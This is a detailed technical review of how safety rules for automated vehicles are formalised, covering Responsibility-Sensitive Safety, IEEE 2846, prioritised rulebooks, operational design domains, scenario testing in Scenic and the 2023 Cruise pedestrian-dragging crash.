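Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked 29 recordings of highway traffic, using a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and found that about 5.9% of the monitored trajectories broke the rules. This rose to 12.3% when they added a rule for pairs of vehicles that were already too close when monitoring began. Maierhofer and colleagues found a much higher rate on German motorways, where 37% of vehicles followed too closely, but RSS does not treat a short gap as a violation in itself. The main RSS formula also never applies to a pair that is too close throughout the monitored period. The added rule does apply to such a pair, but either the lengthwise or the sideways response satisfies it, so a driver who tailgates throughout and steers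 straight can still pass. Hekmatnejad and colleagues did not separate drives in which the rule never applied from those in which the driver responded correctly.

Of the 220 violations of the lengthwise rule, 190 were failures to brake hard enough. Nine others occurred because the front car braked too hard. The formula also forbids this, so the rear car could fail because of the front car's braking. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), which searches simulations for violations, applies the requirements only to the ego vehicle.

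The parameters had a large effect here too. In one busy recording, violations ranged from 20 to 902 across nine sets of values. Raising only the reaction time, from 0.5 to 2 seconds, increased the number of violations from 204 to 606.

### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the most detailed criticism of the distance formula. Weast worked at Intel, which also funded the research, and the aim was to improve RSS rather than reject it.

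Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes than the front one. Suppose both cars in the earlier example are travelling at 30 metres per second, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front one at 4. The rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car is faster for the first second or so and gains almost 1.9 metres in that time, so it hits the front car if it starts any closer than that. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case, which the original proof had excluded by assuming that the rear car had weaker brakes.

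Their other objections are harder to fix with algebra. Braking depends on the friction between tyres and road, and gravity weakens it downhill. A 5% descent reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which would lengthen the gap in the original example from 79 to about 92 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning, which leaves less for braking.

The cars also vary. The one ahead may have upgraded brakes, while the ego vehicle's may be worn, wet or overheated. Even on the same stretch of road, the front car may brake on a cleared track through the snow while the rear car's tyres are on ice beside it. A falling boulder could stop the front car faster than any brakes, and a lorry could spill a slippery load on the road. Sensor readings also contain errors, and a run of bad readings is always possible, however unlikely.

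Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for a range of braking abilities, with both cars at 25 metres per second. If the ego vehicle has excellent brakes and the car ahead has poor ones, 1.4 metres is enough. If the ego vehicle is on ice and the car ahead has excellent grip, it needs 727 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be impractical on a dry summer day.

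Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry highway" and "icy hill", each with its own limits and proof. The car would switch between them as conditions changed. This makes the required distances practical, but the proof holds only if the car has chosen the right category. The car may have to expect ice on a bridge before any sensor can detect the ice. They suggest using temperature, maps and recent weather to estimate the risk, and leave the mathematics of switching for later work.

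### Excess caution

RSS distances can be long even on a good road. The gap in the original example is 2.6 seconds, which leaves plenty of room for other drivers to cut in. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenes, calls these distances "intentionally conservative". It replaces them with a version based on physical limits to find scenes where the tested system fails to avoid an avoidable crash.

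Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a computer can use less cautious values because it can react faster than a person and brake more effectively. If the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap falls to 19 metres, or about 0.6 seconds. But the car must then brake that hard whenever the gap is shorter than that, which would be unpleasant for passengers and demanding for the driver behind. The recorded drivers mostly failed the lengthwise rule because they did not brake at even 4 m/s².

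### Safety and blame

Some have also charged that RSS defines safety by blame. Early versions of the 2017 paper called the moment when a situation becomes dangerous the "blame time". In their slides, Hekmatnejad and colleagues offer an "alternative viewpoint" in which the rules define when an automated system should not be blamed for an accident.

In one of Mobileye's own examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light as a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk and drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, even though the pedestrian is hurt as badly as if it were.

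The reply is that no car can avoid every crash unless it stays parked, and that the fifth rule requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. If another car cuts in and keeps coming, the ego vehicle must brake or swerve if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. This is a good answer to the claim that RSS permits any crash that is someone else's fault. It is less convincing in the pedestrian's case, because the rule applies only once the situation is dangerous and does not require the ego vehicle to slow down beforehand.

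Dividing up responsibility also makes the proof possible. RSS treats the ego vehicle and each other car as a separate pair. If a driver also had a duty to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and a proof would have to consider all the cars together. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) uses a similar principle. Each vehicle is responsible only for the free space that the traffic rules give it, and if every vehicle drives safely in its own space, the traffic as a whole is safe. This approach too assumes that a separate module has solved perception.

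*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. The boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts, so physics alone cannot determine the parameters.

### What IEEE 2846 standardises

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions a driving model should make about other road users. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which slides by IEEE (2022) on the near-final draft define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

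The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of several common situations. These include how hard the car ahead might brake when the ego vehicle is following it, and the sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time of a car alongside. The draft gives these limits as symbols without values, so one company could assume that the car ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s² and another could assume 10 m/s². In the original example, these assumptions give gaps of about 60 and 90 metres.

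Regulators had set few such values by early 2022. The slides mention a German rule that lets a system assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Research has not settled the values either. The slides list studies of pedestrian speed that report figures from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, about as fast as the best sprinters. A car that assumed any pedestrian at the kerb might run that fast could hardly move in a city.

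IEEE has since published guidance on choosing values, IEEE 3321 (April 2025), and an amendment that covers more situations and road users, IEEE 2846a (May 2026). The working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard and states that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies in the group, including Waymo, Zoox and NVIDIA, but not Mobileye, Tesla or Wayve.

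## Ranking rules that cannot all be kept

Sometimes a car has no path that keeps every rule. In Austin, a person riding a scooter in the bike lane fell into the road just ahead of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the lane on its left and came close to the oncoming side of the road. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScenicRules* that the car could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane. A specification that makes both rules absolute does not rank swerving above hitting the rider, because it counts both as failures.

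Absolute rules can also make a car freeze. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a car that must give way to an ambulance, never cross a double yellow line and keep its distance from obstacles. In a narrow or partly blocked lane, there may be no way to do all three. The planning software then finds no solution and stops the car, which leaves it in the ambulance's way. The paper cites reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin.

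When rules conflict, engineers can specify which violations are worse than others. They could instead write an exception for each conflict, as they do when they formalise traffic law, but Halder and colleagues consider it intractable to list every combination of rules that might clash.

### Weighted sums

The most common method is to give each rule a weight and add up the results. Chang and colleagues list nuPlan and NAVSIM among the driving benchmarks that use weights to combine collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort into one number.

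A simple weighted sum, like the rewards in reinforcement learning, can rate a collision above a long delay. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay (made-up figures that neither benchmark uses). A car that waits behind an obstacle for two minutes loses 120 points, so it would have scored higher by forcing its way past and hitting something after a few seconds. With a collision penalty of 1,000 points, the same is true of a wait longer than about 17 minutes.

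Designers can prevent this by setting the whole score to zero after a collision, but doing better on one of the other rules can still make up for breaking another. Halder and colleagues add that the right weights depend heavily on the scenario, and that engineers often have to convert metres, seconds and speeds to a common scale first. Weighted sums remain popular because they are easy to build into standard optimisation software.

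### Rulebooks

Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a more flexible version for nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome keeps the rule and higher for worse violations. Violations are scored because a car that has to break a rule should break it as little as possible. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

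Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some rule of higher priority. In the scooter case, the swerve does worse on lane keeping but better on avoiding collisions, which has higher priority, so the swerve is the better outcome under the rulebook.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths. The top rule is not to get stuck. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come next, with neither ranked above the other, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short.

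| Path | Gets stuck | Leaves the lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Path a is the worst because it breaks the top rule. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But b is better than c on lane keeping and worse on clearance, so the rulebook does not compare them. They are not tied, because a tie would make b better than d, and the rulebook does not compare those two either.

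Censi and colleagues consider these gaps useful because they leave manufacturers some freedom. They also proved that developers can rank an unranked pair of rules, or add a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any existing preference. A company could therefore start with an international rulebook and fill in local details. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse existing preferences, so an important change in traffic law may require engineers to recheck how the car resolves older conflicts.

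### Planning with ranked rules

Halder and colleagues built a planner for rule sets in which every rule ranks above or below every other. It is meant as a fallback for when the ordinary planner cannot find a path that satisfies every rule and a repair step also fails. In their main example, a broken-down car blocks the lane, and the rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane.

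The planner measures each violation using robustness, the margin by which a path satisfies or breaks a formula, and sorts the violations into numbered bands. Band 0 means no violation. Collisions have one further band, progress has six and lane keeping has three. The planner then calculates a single score:

score = 32 × collision band + 4 × progress band + lane band

| Path | Collision band | Progress band | Lane band | Score |
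|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is a weighted sum, but its weights enforce strict priority. The worst lane violation adds 3 points, which is less than one band of progress. The worst progress and lane violations together add 27, which is less than a collision. The method depends on the bands to limit the size of each violation. Without a limit, a large enough lane violation would outweigh a collision, as in the example with delays.

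To find a path with a low score, the planner tries up to 1,000 random variations of steering and acceleration, simulates the next three seconds for each, and shifts its plan towards the variations that scored lowest. It repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations. Halder and colleagues tested it with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, and the planner took 0.38 seconds on average.

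The usual method for strict priority minimises violations of the top rule, then holds that result fixed while it minimises violations of the second, and so on. It took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Even 0.38 seconds, measured on a powerful workstation, is too slow for a car that updates its plan every 0.2 seconds, as the simulated one did.

Because these paths break rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve each one. If the operator or check rejects a path, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. When somebody falls into the road just ahead, only an automated check would be fast enough.

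Engineers can also use ranked rules to judge a drive afterwards. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a test in which a drive fails if another possible path would have broken only lower-priority rules. The swerve around the scooter rider would fail if the car could have avoided the rider just by braking uncomfortably hard. The test requires a reliable model of what the car could have done.

### Comparing rulebooks with people's judgements

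*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) collected people's preferences between ways of driving through the same situation. Most of the researchers worked at Motional, another self-driving car company. They simulated 576 drives through 92 scenarios and showed videos of them in pairs to 65 people, each of whom had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. The participants chose the more reasonable drive in each pair, and the researchers combined 40,560 choices into an overall preference for each of 1,682 pairs. The median participant agreed with the overall preference 84.1% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each person's choices also helped determine the overall preference.

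Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs of drives, mostly because one drive passed too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to one on the right. On the rest, it matched the participants 78.9% of the time. A random forest, a machine learning model that combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% after training on the same violation scores.

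But the random forest made a worse kind of mistake in one scenario, where it ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle. The rulebook could not produce that ranking because avoiding pedestrians was part of its top rule. Of the 34 people who judged that pair, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so some of the other five may have missed a collision.

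#### The 19 rules of ScenicRules

Chang and colleagues used the same data to test a larger rulebook. They collected 19 rules, which could have more than 10^35 different orders, and sorted them into seven groups so that people could rank the groups instead. From highest to lowest, their default order is:

1. Safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of road users.
2. Road compliance, such as staying on the correct side.
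3. Safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother even if breaking them causes no immediate danger.
4. Social interpretability, which makes the car predictable to others.
5. Precautionary measures against foreseeable risks.
6. Progress towards the destination, and
7. passenger comfort, the two groups with the lowest priority.

They summarise a drive's violations in an "error value". A rule that outranks m others has a weight of 2^m, and the error value is the total weight of the rules the drive breaks. In their example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that breaks "no collision" (8) and "right clearance" (1) has an error value of 9, while one that breaks every rule except "no collision" scores only 6. However, the error value ignores how badly a drive breaks each rule, so a scraped bumper and a high-speed crash both add 8.

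The rulebook matched the participants' overall preferences 80.9% of the time, almost as often as the random forest, although it needed no training. Adjusting thresholds such as minimum clearances raised the match to 81.8%. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to disagreement between people. The earlier results partly support this. Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with a decision tree to settle the pairs it couldn't compare, was right for 57.4% of the pairs that divided people almost evenly. It was right for 86.8% of the pairs on which people largely agreed, which still left roughly one in eight wrong.

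The 80.9% is also not evidence of where progress should rank, because Chang and colleagues had to leave progress and comfort out of this test. In their default order, staying on the correct side of the road ranks above progress, so a car behind a broken-down vehicle would wait indefinitely instead of briefly using the oncoming lane. The scenarios had only sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the ego vehicle.

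#### The effect of wording

Small changes in a rule's definition can change the result. Chang and colleagues first required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they required only the car's centre to do so, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs, and its agreement with people fell from 80.97% to 78.95%.

Another change affected the clearance rules, which treat vehicles to the front, left and right separately. The original version defined these directions by the ego vehicle's future path, and the revised version defined them by the way it was pointing. This changed only 23 preferences and raised agreement slightly, to 81.63%, but in 251 cases a different rule decided the comparison. An engineer who wanted to know why the rulebook preferred one drive would often get a different explanation, even where the preference was the same.

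#### Two driving agents

Chang and colleagues also searched for rule violations by two simple driving agents in simulation. One was a hand-written controller that follows a given path, and the other was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers used 200 common scenarios and 27 based on Californian collision reports, and ran 30 variations of each. All the scenarios were written in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. A run counts as a counterexample if the agent breaks at least one rule. The error values in this table are scaled from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken).

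| Scenarios | Counterexamples, hand-written | Counterexamples, learned | Mean error value, hand-written | Mean error value, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

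The counterexample rates are less alarming than they look, because the search was designed to find violations and breaking any one rule is enough. Only about 4% of the drives in Helou and colleagues' data broke none of their 14 rules. The error values are more informative. The learned agent did somewhat worse than the hand-written agent in common scenarios, but in near-accidents its mean error value was at most about half as large.

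### Problems with strict priority

Under strict priority, a tiny improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one path violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100, while another violates the higher rule by 3.006 and the lower rule by 2. Strict priority selects the first path, though most people would probably choose the second.

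Sorting violations into bands helps, because violations of 3.005 and 3.006 usually fall into the same band, and the choice then depends on the lower-ranked rule. But the problem remains at the edges of the bands. If one band ends at 5 kilometres per hour over the speed limit, a path at 4.9 over is preferred to a path at 5.1 over, however much worse it does on the lower-ranked rules.

People do not apply strict priority either. In one of Helou and colleagues' scenarios, all 14 participants preferred a drive that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle on the right, although the rulebook ranked them the other way round. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

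#### Context and responsibility

The best order can also depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that progress might rank above staying on the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty, and that keeping a safe distance should rank higher for a car with weak brakes. When they chose a separate order for each scenario, always with the safety-critical rules at the top, agreement with people rose to 85.97%.

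This probably overstates the benefit, because the other four groups have 24 possible orders, each scenario averages about 18 pairs, and the researchers don't report testing the chosen orders on new pairs. A car on the road would also have to work out which order applies before it acts.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the ego vehicle. The default rulebook preferred a lane change to give them more room, but most participants wanted the car to stay on course because the pedestrians had approached it themselves. Chang and colleagues propose distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause.

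Censi and colleagues had already done this for collisions, and their experiment shows a drawback. In a simulation with left-hand traffic, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. One is driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other is in the opposite lane. The car needs almost 13 metres to stop at the permitted braking rate, so it cannot avoid hitting one of them. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

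#### Uncertainty about which rule applies

No settled method exists for handling cases where a car cannot determine which rule applies. It may be unable to distinguish a person from a plastic bag, or to tell whether flashing lights belong to a school bus. A rulebook can compare outcomes once their violation scores are known, but those scores depend on what the object or the lights actually are.

Strict priority gives absurd results if paths are ranked by the probability of breaking each rule. Suppose that passing a parked van carries a two-in-a-million risk of a collision and waiting behind it a one-in-a-million risk. The car would wait until the van left, however long that took. A weighted sum handles this case better because a long enough delay can outweigh the extra risk. Engineers could instead treat every risk below some limit as zero, but they would have to choose the limit, and small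 risks ignored thousands of times a day may add up to a large one.

Wu and Lyu reject a fixed order of rules because it prevents trade-offs that depend on context. Their method separates negotiable rules from non-negotiable ones. It finds the smallest total violation of the negotiable rules at which a path exists, then searches for paths at or slightly above that total. It estimates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision, its severity and the person's vulnerability. It then discards any path that another path it has found beats on every measure.

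This makes the trade-offs explicit but does not resolve them. The first step adds violations of different rules together. This is a weighted sum with equal weights, so it has the same problem with units. After the second step, a person or program still has to choose one of the remaining paths.

### Who should set the order

NuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", and that these would fall into about a dozen ranked groups. Taken separately, 200 rules would form 19,900 pairs to consider.

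They put human safety first and treat every other priority as open to discussion. They argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and that manufacturers can settle the rest. The simulated collision supports their case, because a company that expects to pay for accidents its cars cause has a financial reason to rank fault above the speed of impact, while the people in the other vehicle would probably choose differently.

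Experts do not agree on the order either. Staying in the lane ranks above giving way at an intersection in Halder and colleagues' 12 rules, but below yielding to other vehicles in the rulebook in Helou and colleagues' study. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how, or how far, automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules.

Surveys could supply some of the missing priorities, especially for matters of courtesy such as how much room to leave a parked car. They are less suitable for collisions. In Helou and colleagues' study, participants watched simulated videos, in which speed and comfort are hard to judge, and a model trained on their answers ranked hitting a pedestrian as the better option. The researchers leave open how to combine such data with the views of experts and regulators.

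Some priorities follow from the law, but companies still have to implement them correctly. Waymo's failure to do so led to its 2025 school bus recall.

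## Stating the conditions under which the rules apply

Every driving rule depends on conditions outside the car. A following distance is safe only if the vehicle ahead cannot brake harder than engineers assumed, and a car can keep out of a closed lane only if something marks the closure. In a formal check, these conditions are part of E, the model of the environment.

Engineers who verify conventional software have an easier task. A device driver, the program that lets a computer use a printer or a disk, exchanges a fixed set of signals with the hardware, so E only has to describe those signals. Seshia and colleagues contrast this with city traffic, where nobody can list everything that might affect the car. Examples include mattresses on the road, stewards with flags and dogs on long leads.

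*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about the environment. Engineers may know how something behaves but not the value of a parameter, such as the braking limit of the car ahead, which they can often estimate from data. They may know that a cyclist is there but not how she will ride. Or they may not know what is there at all. Seshia considers the last two kinds much harder to handle than the first.

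One way to model unpredictable behaviour is to allow all of it. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving along a two-way street and any oncoming car can swerve at any moment. The verifier will find a head-on collision for every vehicle that moves, however well it drives, so the engineers learn nothing about their own. If they assume that oncoming cars stay in their lane, the verifier may find no collisions, but the result no longer covers cases where an oncoming driver falls asleep and drifts out of the lane.

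### Listing the permitted conditions

The usual way to limit E is to define an operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the ego vehicle's own speed. An entry for the freeway part of the airport trip might look like this, with invented values:

| Category | Permitted | Not permitted |
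|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Freeways with marked lanes | Work zones, toll plazas |
| Environmental conditions | Dry weather, or rain up to 2.5 mm an hour | Snow, or visibility below 200 m |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, trucks and motorcycles; ego vehicle up to 65 mph | Pedestrians on the roadway |

The car must be able to check whether each condition in its operational design domain (ODD) holds. It has no rain gauge, so it must estimate rainfall from a windscreen sensor or a weather service. The developer also cannot control some of the conditions. For example, even if the ODD excludes pedestrians, the driver of a broken-down car may get out and walk along the freeway.

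When the specification is written as a formula, the ODD is the "if" part and the rules the car must obey are the "then" part. The formula is true whenever the "if" part is false, as the school bus rule is on a street with no bus. A car that drives into thick fog outside its ODD could therefore do anything without breaking the specification, unless engineers add a rule for leaving the ODD.

That rule has to take effect early. At 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, a car that reacts in one second and slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 134 metres to stop. If it enters a fog bank where it can see only 60 metres, it cannot stop in time to avoid a stationary vehicle inside. The limit of 200 metres in the table leaves a margin if the fog thickens gradually, but not if the car reaches the edge of a dense bank at full speed.

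Work zones are harder to exclude than fog because crews set them up and move them overnight. An ODD without work zones is usable only if the car identifies each one before passing the last exit ahead of it. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets after its cars entered work zones. Removing freeways from service solves the problem, but it also ends service on every stretch of freeway without a work zone.

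Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2018), in *Recognising assumption violations in autonomous systems verification*, point out that verification guarantees nothing once the real environment falls outside the model of it. They propose using the same model first to verify the system and then to check, while the system runs, that the real environment still matches.

### Assumptions the car can check

In introspective environment modelling, engineers start from the car's sensors, its way of driving and the property it must satisfy, then look for assumptions about the surroundings that guarantee the property. The assumptions should rule out as few situations as possible, and the car must be able to check them quickly. They should also fail well before the property does, so that the car has time to react.

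In Seshia's example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second past a slow queue in the lane to its right. Any of the first five cars in the queue, A to E, might pull out. The ego vehicle's laser sensor covers the whole scene and, for simplicity, never makes a mistake. Seshia assumes that the ego vehicle can stop within 40 metres, so it can ignore cars C, D and E, which are further away. The lanes are 3 metres wide and the cars 2 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has to move about 1 metre sideways to get in the way. The resulting assumption is:

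G[0,Δ] (sideways speed of A < 1 m/s and sideways speed of B < 0.5 m/s)

Δ is the few milliseconds until the next sensor reading, when the ego vehicle checks again.

Seshia's example mistakenly allows 2 seconds for the stop, but steady braking from 20 metres per second over 40 metres takes 4 seconds. Car B would have twice as long to drift across, so its limit might have to be nearer 0.25 metres per second. This error supports Seshia's argument that a program should derive such assumptions, because deriving them by hand is tedious.

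An assumption can also be sufficient but often false. A driver who moves over by one 3-metre lane in 4 seconds averages 0.75 metres per second sideways, so an ordinary lane change by car B exceeds the limit. The ego vehicle could prepare for this by slowing down. With the same brakes, it could stop from 10 metres per second within 10 metres, so only cars closer than that would matter.

#### Hidden road users

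Seshia would like to guarantee that the distance to every object stays above zero. The car cannot check this for objects it has not detected, so he replaces "every object" with "every object the sensors detect" and limits the rule to the next few seconds. The replacement is valid only if the sensors detect everything relevant. Suppose an undetected pedestrian is walking between two vans in the queue and is about to step out in front of the ego vehicle. The assumption about cars A and B still holds, and the monitor reports no problem.

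Engineers can instead have the car treat each hidden area as if somebody might be in it. They then need to assume a maximum speed for that person, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The same method works for people the car detected and then lost. If a pedestrian was 3 metres away when the car lost track of her, and she can move at up to 2 metres per second, a second later she could be anywhere between 1 and 5 metres away. After another half-second, she could be touching the car. A specification could require the car to treat every such position as possibly occupied until its sensors show that the space is empty.

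#### Deriving the assumptions automatically

Seshia describes a program that analyzes a simplified road divided into squares. Car A has to follow car B but can see only two squares ahead, and car C may get between them. The program looks for assumptions under which A can keep following B. If these are about to fail, A hands control to its human driver early enough for the driver to respond. A robotaxi has no driver, so it needs a different response.

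### Describing a range of scenes

Scenic is a programming language for describing many traffic scenes at once. A Scenic program contains ranges and choices instead of fixed values, and each simulation run draws one scene from them. Chang and colleagues give a program in which the ego vehicle drives straight across a junction and a second car follows its own lane. These are some of its main lines, slightly simplified:

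| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ADV_SPEED = VerifaiRange(7, 10)` | The second car aims for a speed between 7 and 10 metres per second |
| `SAFETY_DIST = VerifaiRange(10, 20)` | The ego vehicle brakes if an object comes within a set distance, between 10 and 20 metres |
| `intersection = Uniform(fourWay)` | Choose any four-way junction on the map, all equally likely |
| `egoInitLane = Uniform(incomingLanes)` | Choose one of the lanes leading into it |
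| `ego = new Car at egoSpawnPt` | Put the ego vehicle at a random point along that lane |
| `adversary = new Car at advSpawnPt` | Add the second car |

To test a driving system, engineers let it control the ego vehicle in place of the simple braking behaviour.

The number of possible programs grows quickly with the number of road users. With up to three other road users, Chang and colleagues count more than a million combinations of type, position and manoeuvre. For two other cars, they find 1,616 distinct feasible combinations. Adding one pedestrian, who either crosses the street or walks along the sidewalk, doubles this to 3,232. These counts leave out speeds and distances, which vary within each program.

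A million programs are too many to test thoroughly, so Chang and colleagues selected 100 of the 3,232 combinations, each time adding the one least like those already chosen. Every combination they left out differs from a selected one in at most two of seven attributes, but two attributes can still make a big difference. "A car ahead is going straight" and "an oncoming car is turning left" differ just in position and manoeuvre, yet only the oncoming car is about to cross the ego vehicle's path.

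The ranges also give little information about how often things happen. `Uniform` makes a quiet junction as likely as a busy one, so if 3% of simulated runs break a rule, the rate on real roads could be much higher or lower. A program also contains only what somebody put into it. To add rarer events, Chang and colleagues had a language model turn Californian collision reports into Scenic programs. This took about 30 seconds per program, and most needed only minor corrections. Collision reports include events that engineers might never have imagined, but only ones that have already happened.

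#### Checking that the intended scene occurred

A simulated scene does not always go as planned, because the ego vehicle's actions affect it. In a test meant to show another car cutting in, the ego vehicle may slow down so early that the other car changes lanes too far ahead to count as cutting in. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta therefore check each simulated drive against both the rule and the intended scene.

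| | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Intended scene occurred | The test passes | The system has failed a relevant test |
| Intended scene did not occur | Good driving in an unexpected situation | Failure in an unexpected situation |

Both results in the bottom row can mean that the environment model needs revising. A test that checked only the rule would count the early-braking drive as a successful response to a cut-in.

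#### Leaving the car a way out

Another problem is a scene in which no car could have avoided the crash. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, accept a scene only if the ego vehicle has a legitimate response once the danger is observable. Their program first plans the dangerous manoeuvre, such as a cut-in, against an ego vehicle that has not yet reacted. It then fixes that manoeuvre and looks for a safe response. When the researchers instead let both vehicles adjust to each other, the attacking car cut in and braked to a standstill, causing a collision even though the specification required only an unsafe gap.

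The public data could express 16 types of pre-crash situation, and the method produced at least one valid scene for 11 of them from written descriptions. Including only avoidable crashes is a sensible way to remove unfair tests, but it leaves out tests of how the car behaves after it has hit someone.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. It released both reports (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

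| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against her signal |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
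| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car's model of its environment was incomplete even before the impact. The software predicted where the Nissan and the pedestrian would go and checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided all contact by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, though Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

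#### The perception error

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes what the software was meant to do after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The choice depended on what it had hit, which part of the car had made contact, and how severe the collision seemed.

The car had hit the pedestrian with its front, which should have led to an emergency stop. But she was lying so low that the laser sensors detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. Exponent identified this as the root cause of the second movement. An error in the map contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

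The software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage. Exponent found no hardware or software faults.

#### The gap in the specified behaviour

If the software had been right that the car hit her with its side, the car would still have pulled over, as designed, even though a person hit that way can fall in front of a rear wheel. The rule allowed the car to move without first locating the person.

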